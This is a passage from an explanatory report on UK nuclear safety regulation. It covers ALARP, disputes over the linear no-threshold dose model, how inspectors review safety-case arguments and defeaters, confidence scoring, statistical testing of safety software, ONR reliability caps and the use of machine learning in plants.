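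The government had already tried to change how people apply ALARP. In February 2026 it published nine principles, written with regulators and industry, in *Ways of Working*. They also cover "best available techniques", a similar test in environmental regulation. According to ONR, the principles encourage early discussion, clear evidence and openness to different ways of demonstrating compliance. The effort put into a demonstration should also be proportionate to the risk.

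The document usefully warns that cautious assumptions can accumulate when analysts assess very unlikely events. If an analyst doubles the estimate at each of four steps to be safe, the final figure is 16 times too high, and the company may pay for protection against a risk that hardly exists. Otherwise the principles are mostly a reminder, since they do not change the law or any of the numbers, and ONR says it has long worked this way.

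A bigger change could come from the expert panel on tolerability, which the UK government promised in March. The government asked it to examine how the nuclear industry applies the framework and to define the terms clearly, including what regulators should expect when a risk is already in the broadly acceptable region. The panel's remit excludes changes to the framework itself, the legal dose limits and the assumption that risk is proportional to dose.

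The panel was due to report by June 2026. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings on 27 July, and at the end of September Wangmo listed the government's clarification of risk definitions among the overdue items. No findings seem to have appeared by early December.

### The dispute over very low doses

These calculations assume the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely free of risk. Researchers have good evidence of harm at high doses. Below about 100 mSv, the effect is too small to separate reliably from other causes of cancer, so the model extrapolates from higher doses.

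Reformers object to how regulators use that line. In November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, called for a simpler approach to very low doses, so that money goes where it gives people real protection. According to World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026), the association complains of a "double standard": nobody controls the doses people get from food or flights, but regulators control planned exposures from human activities, however small.

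The comparison is partly persuasive. If the ICRP's 5 per cent figure holds at low doses, the average British dose of 2.6 mSv carries a risk of about 1.3 in 10,000 a year, which is above the level ONR treats as unacceptable for the public, yet people do not move house to avoid natural radiation. But a company cannot justify adding to a risk merely because the natural risk is larger, and people near a nuclear site have not chosen their extra dose as they would choose to take a flight.

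Fingleton argues that the government, rather than individual regulators, should set a national standard for tolerable risk, to correct what he sees as an overly cautious culture. This makes sense in principle, because a scientific estimate of a risk doesn't determine how much of it a country should accept. But it would also make the standard easier to change when a government wants reactors built quickly.

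The dispute has gone further in the United States, where an executive order in May 2025 described both the linear no-threshold model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) as unscientific. ALARA is the international counterpart of ALARP for radiation doses. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC has proposed removing ALARA from its rules after 50 years. Companies would still have to meet the dose limits, but would no longer have to go below them where they reasonably could. The proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that ALARA was a fair idea, but in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures and left them unsure what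 counted as reasonable.

Guerra and Khlaaf defend both the model and ALARA. They list three common criticisms of the model: the evidence of harm at very low doses is weak, the scientists who adopted it in the 1950s may have been biased, and cells can repair some radiation damage. They reply that critics quote these points selectively. Some studies suggest that low doses are more dangerous than the model predicts, and the alternatives, such as a safe threshold, lack strong evidence from people exposed to low doses. The ICRP and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation have considered the competing evidence and repeatedly kept the model.

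ALARA means weighing a lower dose against technical difficulty, cost and social factors, and it allows a company to stop when a further reduction would cost too much. Guerra and Khlaaf also reject the idea that it means making doses as small as possible. They want companies or regulators that apply ALARA too cautiously to correct that and keep the principle.

The air filters in the Nuclear Regulatory Review are a good test of this argument. If the review's figure of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit refers to the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters spared a person 0.0001 mSv a year, or an annual risk of death of about 5 in a billion under the linear model. Even if 10,000 people each avoided that dose for 60 years, the filters would avert only 0.003 deaths, worth £6,000 at the illustrative value used earlier. A proper ALARP test using the linear model would therefore probably have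 rejected expensive filters, which suggests that Guerra and Khlaaf are right about where the fault lies, at least in this case.

They also believe that governments are weakening nuclear safety standards partly to supply electricity for AI data centres, and that AI companies and defence departments have too much interest in the outcome to decide what risk the public should bear. These concerns are a good reason to examine who sets the standards, but they do not show that any particular level is wrong. The British government has kept the linear model, and someone who accepts that model can still think inspectors should ignore a dose of 0.1 mSv.

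Abandoning the linear model would affect the assessment of accidents much more than that of routine doses. Suppose an accident gave a million people 2 mSv each. The linear model predicts about 100 deaths, enough for the accident to count under Risk Indicator 9. A model with a safe threshold of 100 mSv predicts none. The accident would then add nothing to the societal risk estimate, which would remove most of the case for spending money to prevent it. Guerra and Khlaaf warn of this effect, arguing that dropping the linear model could lead to less rigorous plant designs.

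## Judging the argument and its evidence

A low risk estimate is worth little if the reasoning behind it is poor. ONR's 2026 guide to safety cases, TAG-001, lists nine qualities for inspectors to look for, with symptoms of failure for each.

| Quality | What it means | A symptom of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | The case describes the plant, people and processes as they are | The plant has aged or changed, but the description has not |
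| Usable | Its users can find and understand what they need | Readers cannot follow the trail from claims to evidence |
| Complete | It covers all activities, faults, hazards and safety measures | The ALARP argument appears at the end, after the company has made its decisions |
| Evidential | Verifiable evidence supports the claims | Expert judgement fills gaps without enough challenge |
| Robust | It applies sound principles, such as defence in depth, in proportion to the risk | Probability estimates or procedures make up for weak engineering |
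| Integrated | It deals with links to other facilities, services and cases | Claims about outside power or water supplies lack evidence |
| Balanced | It recognises strengths, weaknesses and uncertainty | Weak arguments explain away difficulties |
| Forward-thinking | It considers the facility's whole life, including decommissioning | Nobody has clearly identified the work needed to keep the case valid |
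| Implementable | It identifies what people must do to make the claims true | Operators have to search the text for their instructions |

ONR does not rank the nine, but accuracy probably comes first, because even a sound argument is useless if it misdescribes the plant. Lack of balance is harder to spot. ONR warns of a "good news culture", in which authors assume that the plant is safe and play down anything awkward. One sign is that a company defers an easily fixed shortfall to a plan with vague dates. Another is that it uses a probabilistic analysis to justify doing nothing and leaves out the uncertainties. An inspector should be more suspicious of a safety case that lists no weaknesses than of one that lists several.

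### What diagrams add and hide

An inspector has to find the argument before testing it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of safety cases, describes reviewers doing "industrial archaeology" to uncover arguments buried in documents. Safety case writers may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

Diagrams can help readers quickly see which evidence belongs to which claim, and whether any claim has nothing beneath it. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain claims, parallelograms explain how the author has divided a claim into smaller ones, and circles refer to evidence. Other symbols give context, such as a definition or the list of hazards.

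An arrow in a GSN diagram looks the same whether the inference is good or bad. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives an example from a diagram about European air traffic. The diagram used four statements to support the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three were claims that various parts of the training had been specified, which does not show that the training works.

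Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped to develop GSN, called this sort of problem "the illusion of pictures", meaning that colourful, hyperlinked diagrams give both authors and readers too much confidence. ONR reproduces his warning for its inspectors. If ONR required diagrams, some companies would draw them only for ONR. It lets the dutyholder choose the notation so that inspectors concentrate on whether the reasoning and evidence show that the plant is safe.

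### Testing the claim, the steps and the evidence

A pressure relief valve makes a convenient example. Suppose a vessel holds steam and can safely withstand 11 bar. A spring-loaded valve should open at 10 bar and let steam out before the pressure gets that high. (All the figures for this valve are illustrative.)

The company first claims that the relief valve makes the vessel safe. An inspector cannot test this, because it does not specify the danger or the conditions. A better claim is that the relief valve keeps the pressure at or below 11 bar whenever the vessel contains steam, in every overpressure fault on the plant's fault list. The new wording also makes it clear that the claim covers only overpressure. A corroded vessel could burst at 8 bar, so the safety case needs a separate argument about corrosion.

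Checking the top claim first is worth the time. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An assessor who went straight to the test results could miss such an error.

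The company supports its revised top claim with two smaller claims: the valve opens by the time the pressure reaches 10 bar, and once open it releases steam faster than any fault on the list can supply it. The inspector asks whether the top claim could still be false if both smaller claims are true.

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a Californian research institute, have made this test stricter in a method called Assurance 2.0. The smaller claims must together entail the larger one, as in a proof, and every step needs a written justification (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). If the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one, the step is either a fallacy or missing a claim. Any conditions the step depends on go into a "side-claim". For the valve, the side-claim is that only a valve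 that fails to open or is too small can stop the steam escaping.

The method originally allowed only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing one claim with another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating a result and bringing in evidence. This limits the number of ways an argument can go wrong. Software can check that the pieces fit together, but not that the justifications are true.

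Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a safety argument are only plausible. An engineer might object that such an argument is not a proof, since nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule puts the doubt about the list into a side-claim, where a reviewer can find and challenge it. This makes the doubt much harder to overlook, though it does not reduce it.

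The assessor next examines the evidence, which is the company's certificate showing that the valve opened at 9.9 bar on a test bench. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this the measured claim. The useful claim is that the valve will open by 10 bar on the plant, perhaps after a year of heat and deposits. A safety case needs an argument to get from the measured claim to the useful one, and many leave it out.

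To judge how much the certificate helps, they suggest a confirmation measure, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One version, set out in Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, comes from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false) ]

Suppose the workshop cleans each valve before testing it. A valve that works on the plant passes 98 per cent of the time, but a valve that sticks on the plant passes 70 per cent of the time, because cleaning removes the deposits that made it stick. The ratio of the two pass rates is only 1.4. If the workshop tests each valve before cleaning it, a sticking valve might pass only 7 per cent of the time, which would raise the ratio to 14.

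The measure is useful because overall confidence can hide weak evidence. If the inspector was already 95 per cent sure of the valve, the first test raises that to about 96 per cent, a high figure to which the test contributed almost nothing. The second test raises it to 99.6 per cent.

The inspector also has to check what the company is uncertain about. Suppose the worst fault supplies 4 kg of steam a second, give or take 10 per cent, and the valve can release 5 kg a second. The true flow could be as high as 4.4 kg a second, which the valve can handle. Some years later the company modifies the plant, the worst flow rises to 4.6 kg a second, and an engineer points out that this is still below 5. But with the same 10 per cent uncertainty, the flow could reach 5.06 kg a second, which is too much for the valve. The engineer has treated the margin that covered this uncertainty as spare capacity.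 ONR lists this kind of unjustified erosion of margins among its symptoms of failure, though it also warns against accumulating excessive pessimism.

Many of these arguments recur from plant to plant. Assurance 2.0 lets authors write them once as "theories", which are reusable arguments for a particular method or type of equipment that state when they apply. For example, a theory of bench testing might require a test before cleaning. The inspector could then concentrate on whether the plant meets the theory's conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby think standards bodies should publish theories instead of guidelines. That could save much repeated work, but a mistake in a popular theory would affect every safety case that used it.

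### A defeater and its repair

The last test is to look for reasons why the claim might be false. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. According to *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, Kelly first brought the idea into the review of safety cases, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on exceptions that invalidate an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

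- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. A record of the relief valve sticking at another plant would be one.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a test bench with a faulty pressure gauge.
- An undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the inference, so that the supporting claims can be true and the conclusion false.

Suppose a reviewer notices on a drawing that there is a hand-operated isolating valve in the pipe between the vessel and the relief valve. If someone leaves the isolating valve closed, steam cannot reach the relief valve. The vessel could then burst even if both of the company's smaller claims are true, so this possibility is an undercutting defeater directed at the side-claim.

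Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat whatever a defeater targets as unsupported until someone resolves it, along with every claim that depends on it. Here that includes the top claim. The reviewer investigates and builds a small argument in favour of the defeater:

1. The isolating valve is on the plant as well as on the drawing.
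2. Technicians close it once a year to remove the relief valve for testing.
3. Nothing ensures that they open it again before the vessel returns to service.

The company replies that its maintenance procedure includes a step for reopening the valve. This is a second-level defeater because it attacks point 3 of the reviewer's argument. The reviewer rejects it because a technician could skip that step and nobody else checks. The reviewer's original defeater stands, so the company has to change the plant as well as the document.

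The company first proposes to remove the isolating valve and test the relief valve only when the vessel is shut down. This creates a new doubt, because the vessel shuts down only every two years. The time between tests would double, and the company has no evidence about valves that have gone two years without a test. The company then settles on two relief valves, each large enough by itself, with a changeover valve that always leaves one of them connected. Technicians can keep testing every year. The company adds a third smaller claim to the safety case, that steam always has an open path to a working relief valve, and supports it with drawings and inspection records. Point 3 is now false, which refutes the original defeater.

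Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping refuted defeaters in the file as commentary. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the potential impact. The reason is especially important for a dismissal, because later reviewers need to check it. In this example, an engineer who wants to simplify the pipework 15 years from now could read in the record why the changeover valve is there.

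Some doubts will remain, such as the chance that a bird nests in the discharge pipe between inspections. The company can accept such a doubt as residual if it shows that the risk is negligible. Reviewers should also count the residual doubts, because a hundred negligible doubts may not be negligible together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, explains that a safety case is incomplete until every potential defeater has been dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt.

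A reviewer can go further and build a counter-case, a structured argument that the system has not been shown to be safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's original manifesto, recommends both counter-cases and a systematic search for defeaters. For the vessel, the reviewer would start from the claim that the pressure can exceed 11 bar and look for every way that could happen. This reviewer is more likely to find the isolating valve than one who checks the company's two claims in turn, and is less prone to confirmation bias.

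Under Assurance 2.0, authors and assessors should stop work on an assurance case only when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision, a demanding standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. It is difficult to apply because people have to judge what is credible, and a reviewer who has never seen an isolating valve left closed may not think of that possibility.

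### How well reviewers find flaws

There is little evidence on how well people do this work. In 2006, two members of the team behind the air traffic example independently read three real safety cases and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that non-specialists could follow. The cases covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a Swiss store for radioactive waste in a clay formation, and the safety of European airspace as a whole. The last column below is calculated from Greenwell and colleagues' totals.

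| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Different flaws after discussion | Flaws both found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Swiss waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Only eight of the 45 flaws were found by both reviewers. Part of the gap came from a difference in marking. One argument repeated the same bad inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few, while reviewer B marked every instance. But they also disagreed about which passages were ambiguous. Each found two in the first safety case, and none of them matched. They did agree on some serious errors, such as concluding that the whole airspace is safe because each region is, without considering aircraft that cross between regions.

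Reviewer A, who had more training in logic, found a greater variety of flaws. This suggests that training helps, although two reviewers are too few to prove it. The study had no list of correct answers, so nobody knows how many flaws both reviewers missed. Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, and planned controlled trials to test whether the list improved reviewers' accuracy.

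Cyra and Górski later tested how consistently people grade arguments. Thirty-one master's students, in three groups, rated the strength of conclusions on a five-point scale, sometimes rating the same conclusion twice. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, report that a student's two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. A one-point difference could easily turn a good argument into a mediocre one. Experienced inspectors may be more consistent, but the experiment did not test them.

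The simplest lesson is to have more than one person read the most important arguments, working separately before they discuss their findings. A regulator that divides a safety case among specialists may have only one person checking each argument. Language models could be useful as extra readers, since a reviewer can reject a bad suggestion fairly quickly. But a long list of weak objections would take time away from the serious ones.

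### Scoring confidence

One response to disagreement among reviewers is to replace their judgement with a calculation, and researchers have proposed many ways to do this. Typically, an analyst scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway, both of NASA, examined 12 of these techniques. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could and then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no worked example in the original papers, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

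One problem was that good evidence could hide bad evidence. In an example with 21 hazards, the top claim scored 0.801 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard very poor, the score fell only to 0.765. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

In another technique, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90 to 86 per cent when confidence that the list of hazards was complete was cut from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent. A third technique scored a hazard log partly on whether someone independent had checked it and whether information existed on the competence of the staff. Two incompetent engineers could get top marks, because records of their incompetence counted as information.

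Supporters of the techniques had only weak evidence. Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to set up their formula and to test it. In a survey about a different technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but their opinions do not show that it works. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these scores to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

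The fullest reply is Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). They accept most of the examples but attribute the problem to calculating confidence too early. In their method, reviewers first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. Reviewers would therefore reject the argument with one very poor piece of evidence, and the hazard list that almost nobody believed was complete, before calculating a score. If they calculated one for the hazard list anyway, the formula would multiply by confidence in the list, so the result would be close to zero instead of 86 per cent.

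Their answer to the example of relabelled hazards is less convincing. They call it contrived, because authors should divide a claim along natural lines, and splitting evidence into smaller parts should lower confidence in each part. But two competent engineers can reasonably divide the same hazards differently, and the formula still depends on someone adjusting the scores correctly.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their minds about their earlier formulas. One multiplied together the confidence in each of the smaller claims. With 20 claims at 99 per cent each, that gives about 82 per cent, so a large safety case would always score badly however good it was. They now recommend multiplying only for particular kinds of step. Under the new method, the formula depends on why the author divided the claim. Two independent tests of the same property can raise confidence, while confidence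 in claims about separate parts of a system is averaged, weighted by their importance.

The reply defends the calculation by leaving the hardest work to reviewers, who have to notice the poor evidence before the formula is applied. The 2006 study suggests that reviewers often notice different things. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with reasoning and worked examples, so it still needs the kind of trial that Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as checking whether different analysts reach similar scores for the same argument.

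Words can also be ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people involved in the Bay of Pigs invasion understood a "fair chance" of success differently. They suggest using numbers mainly to compare arguments, find the weakest part of one, or decide how much evidence a less critical system needs. An inspector could use a score this way to choose where to sample next, even without trusting it enough to accept the safety case on that basis.

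## Judging software whose failure rate is hard to measure

A probabilistic safety analysis needs a failure rate for every component that matters. For a pump or a valve, engineers can usually get one from the records of similar equipment. Software that shuts down a reactor may be unique to one design and is rarely needed outside tests, so it has almost no operating record. Testing can provide some of the missing evidence, but the amount required grows quickly as the claimed failure rate gets lower.

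### Why copies of a program fail together

Pumps mostly fail because parts wear out or break, which happens at different times in different pumps. If two pumps each fail on 1 demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 demand in 10,000.

Software does not wear out. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (TAG-046, 2023) explains that software failures come from systematic faults, which are in the program from the start. A fault causes a failure only when a particular combination of inputs and stored values makes the computer run the faulty code. Two copies of a program that receive the same inputs therefore tend to fail together, so the second copy adds little protection.

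A software fault shared by the main and backup guidance units destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. According to the inquiry report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (Lions and colleagues, 1996), both units ran the same software and shut down when a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the format the program used. The software had worked on Ariane 4, which picked up horizontal speed more slowly.

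Engineers cannot avoid the problem by testing every input. A program that reads two sensors, each giving a 32-bit number, has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of readings. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years, and longer if the result also depended on earlier readings.

### The zero-failure test

Statistical testing uses a random sample of demands instead. Suppose a protection system fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it gets through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 99 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a system exactly at that limit should have only a 1 per cent chance of passing:

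(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.01

n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,000

A worse system is even less likely to pass. The 99 per cent describes how rarely the test passes a bad system, not the probability that this system is good. That probability also depends on how plausible it was that the system was good before the test.

If the testers allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

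(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.01

With p at 1 in 10,000, n rises to about 66,000. The testers should choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan for 46,000 demands and extend the test only after seeing a failure, a system at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The larger figure also assumes that nobody changes the software after the failure. ONR expects the dutyholder to correct any failure and retest the revised version, so a single failure usually means starting the tests again.

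| Claim | Confidence | Failures allowed | Testing needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 99% | 0 | 4,600 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 50% | 0 | 7,000 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 95% | 0 | 30,000 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 99% | 0 | 46,000 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 99% | 1 | 66,000 demands |
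| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands | 99% | 0 | 460,000 demands |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 99% | 0 | 525,000 years |

A test of 46,000 demands is difficult but possible. At ten minutes each, one test rig would need about 320 days. Even a system that fails on only 1 demand in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once during the test.

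The last row of the table is for software that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls. Aviation regulators use roughly one in a billion per flight hour as the target for catastrophic failures. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rate × t). At the target rate, this chance falls to 1 per cent after 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running at once would need more than 50 years to reach that total.

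Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the very low failure rates required of such software cannot feasibly be measured. They also rejected two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly testers stop finding faults. The other was to combine several separately written programs, which helps to reach such low rates only if someone can show that the programs fail independently.

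Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), starting from what an assessor can reasonably believe. Suppose the assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate, and the software then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The assessor should give it only about a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. Anyone who is confident that it will run for a billion hours without failure must therefore base most of that confidence on something other than testing, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the other available evidence was strong enough.

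### When 46,000 successes prove too little

The calculation holds only under certain conditions, most of which ONR sets out for its inspectors:

- The testers choose demands at random, in the proportions that the plant would produce.
- One test cannot affect another, so the system starts each one in the same state.
- The system on test has the same configuration as the one in the plant.
- The testers can tell whether each response was correct.

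The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose 1 per cent of real demands come from a kind of pipe break that the testers never simulated, and the software fails on 5 per cent of those. The software would then fail on 1 in 2,000 demands overall, five times the claimed limit, but it could pass all 46,000 tests.

Judging the responses can also be difficult, because the testers need an independent way to work out the correct response to each of thousands of demands. ONR notes that much of the effort goes into defining the tests and building the equipment to run them. It also restricts statistical testing to systems that respond to demands, which excludes control systems that run continuously.

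The result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. ONR expects a full retest even when engineers rebuild the same program with a new version of the compiler, the tool that translates it into machine code, unless they can show that the machine code has not changed.

### Production excellence and independent checking

ONR highly recommends statistical testing but does not let the safety case for software rest on it alone. In a common position on safety-critical software, published by ONR, nuclear regulators from several countries describe it as widely accepted that an assessor must also examine how the system was specified, designed and coded.

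ONR expects a case with two parts. The first, production excellence, concerns the work that produced the system. The supplier should follow current standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it before installation, and people who did not specify, design or make it should run the tests on site.

The second part is independent confidence-building, in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods. The team might analyse the source code without running it (static analysis), check the specification for mistakes, and assess whether the supplier's tests were good enough. For the most important systems, ONR expects another party to judge whether this team chose adequate checks.

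The independent team normally starts after the supplier has finished its own checks, by which point an excellent process should have left few faults to find. If the team finds many, the dutyholder has to re-examine the production process for similar errors, as well as correcting the faults found, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

A supplier may also have a known weakness, such as poor records of its code reviews. The dutyholder can compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness, perhaps a static analysis of the code, but cannot also count that analysis as independent confidence-building. That requires a suitably different check, though static analysis with another tool can be enough.

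This approach is hard to apply to ordinary commercial products. Many modern sensors contain software, and the manufacturer may not want to show its source code to a nuclear company that buys only a few. ONR expects the dutyholder to make reasonable efforts to get the code. If those efforts fail, the dutyholder should explain what it tried and show that it has no reasonably practicable alternative.

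### The cap on reliability claims

ONR's inspectors should not accept a claim that a computer-based system fails on fewer than about 3 in 10 demands unless there is a robust justification for it. How low a failure rate they can then accept depends on the system's safety class, where class 1 is the most important.

| Class | Usual claim: fails on no more than | Best claim if the evidence is strong |
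| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100 demands |

ONR does not normally accept a claim that a single computer-based safety system has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. It bases this limit on several sources, including international guidance and the 1998 report *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*. The limit is also about the lowest failure probability that statistical testing can demonstrate in a reasonable time. ONR accepts that better software engineering might one day justify a stronger claim. It may already accept a lower figure as a best estimate in a probabilistic analysis, but not as the basis for judging the system itself.

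A company could try to get around the cap by multiplying several modest claims. Three minor control systems, each claimed to fail on 1 demand in 10, would appear to fail together on only 1 in 1,000. ONR warns inspectors about this because the systems may share a fault. The combined claim for all such systems in one fault sequence should normally be no better than about 1 in 10.

### A second system of a different kind

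Some accidents are so serious that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands is not good enough. At Sizewell B, the reactor protection as a whole could fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. According to ONR, this was typically divided into 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one.

Multiplying those figures is valid only if the secondary system is no more likely to fail on demands where the primary fails than on others. If it fails on 1 in 100 of those demands, the combined figure is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times worse than the claim. Sizewell B's safety case relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which is unlikely to share a software fault with the primary.

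Programmers tend to find the same problems difficult, so using two different computer systems may give less protection than it seems to. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from one specification. Versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

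ONR still calls the independence of two complex computer systems an open question. When the requirement goes beyond the cap, it currently expects the second layer to be a simple hardware system. The backup that EDF and AREVA added to the UK EPR fits this expectation. ONR may accept two computer-based systems as a special case, if an independent assessment covers everything that could make them fail together.

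Keeping the second system simple also makes it easier to put a limit on the chance that both systems fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, point out that a simple enough system may have no design faults. The chance that a design fault makes it fail alongside the first system is then at most the first system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second contains a fault. If these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the chance is at most 1 in 10 million. This calculation doesn't assume that the two systems fail independently. The assessor still has to justify the 1 in 1,000, which is much easier for a few relays than for 100,000 lines of code.

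### Whether a good process means a low failure rate

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, also sets more objectives as the consequences of failure get worse. Unlike ONR, which attaches a failure rate to each class of system, DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not imply any particular failure rate. Aviation has a numerical target for catastrophic failures, but DO-178C does not claim that compliant software meets it.

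Critics think this puts too much weight on process. A committee of the US National Research Council argued in *Software for Dependable Systems* (Jackson, Thomas and Millett, 2007) that following a good process is not enough evidence that software is dependable. For example, a team can hold every review on schedule and still miss the same fault in all of them. The committee wanted developers to state exactly which properties they claim and give direct evidence for each.

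The best defence of DO-178C is its record. Bloomfield and Rushby reported that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. This is impressive evidence for the standard as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each objective contributes, or how much of the record is due to experienced engineers and a cautious industry. It is also weak evidence that a company could make a completely different kind of software safe by adopting the same paperwork.

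In principle, process evidence could support claims that testing never could. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it never fails dangerously, however long it runs. But that confidence is hard to justify. The zero-failure calculation works for programs as well as for demands. If 29 comparable programs from the same process all had no dangerous faults, an assessor could be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of such programs have none. However, engineers can usually say only that nobody has found a dangerous fault in the 29.

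ONR's combination seems sounder than relying on process alone, because the independent team can discover that a process was worse than its records suggest. However, the figures for each class are still judgements, which ONR describes as indicative, and not measured failure rates for software built to each standard. An inspector should treat "1 in 1,000" for a class 2 system as a limit on what the company may claim, and be wary if a risk calculation later uses it as an observed failure rate.

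### Machine learning inside nuclear plants

Nuclear plants already use AI, mostly outside their safety systems. In August 2026, the American company Atomic Canyon launched an assistant for nuclear plants (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). By October, most of the 94 American reactors had accepted an offer to bring AI into their operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

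An assistant that only answers questions can still affect safety. In its advice on cyber security, ONR tells dutyholders to count a computer system as important to safety if its information can influence actions operators must take for safety. An assistant used to find old maintenance reports might not qualify, but it probably would if operators asked it for a pressure limit during a fault.

Machine learning makes both parts of ONR's approach harder to apply. Engineers train a model on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation, so there may be no complete specification to check it against. Static analysis can find errors in the code that runs the model, but it reveals little about whether the model has learned to recognise a crack.

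Principle EDS.21 in ONR's 2026 draft covers any safety system that relies on software or programmable logic. It keeps the combination of good production and independent assessment, and allows diverse systems where one alone cannot be shown to be reliable enough. It does not mention machine learning or set a numerical cap. A trained model runs as software, so an inspector could reasonably apply the principle to it. Under another draft principle, the reliability claimed for any equipment should take account of its novelty, which would also count against a strong claim for such a model.

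EDS.21 calls for standards that reflect international consensus, but ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) acknowledges that AI may lack a recognised consensus on suitable methods of assurance. A company that wanted to put machine learning in a reactor protection system would therefore struggle to show production excellence, and would need an unusually strong case from independent checks.

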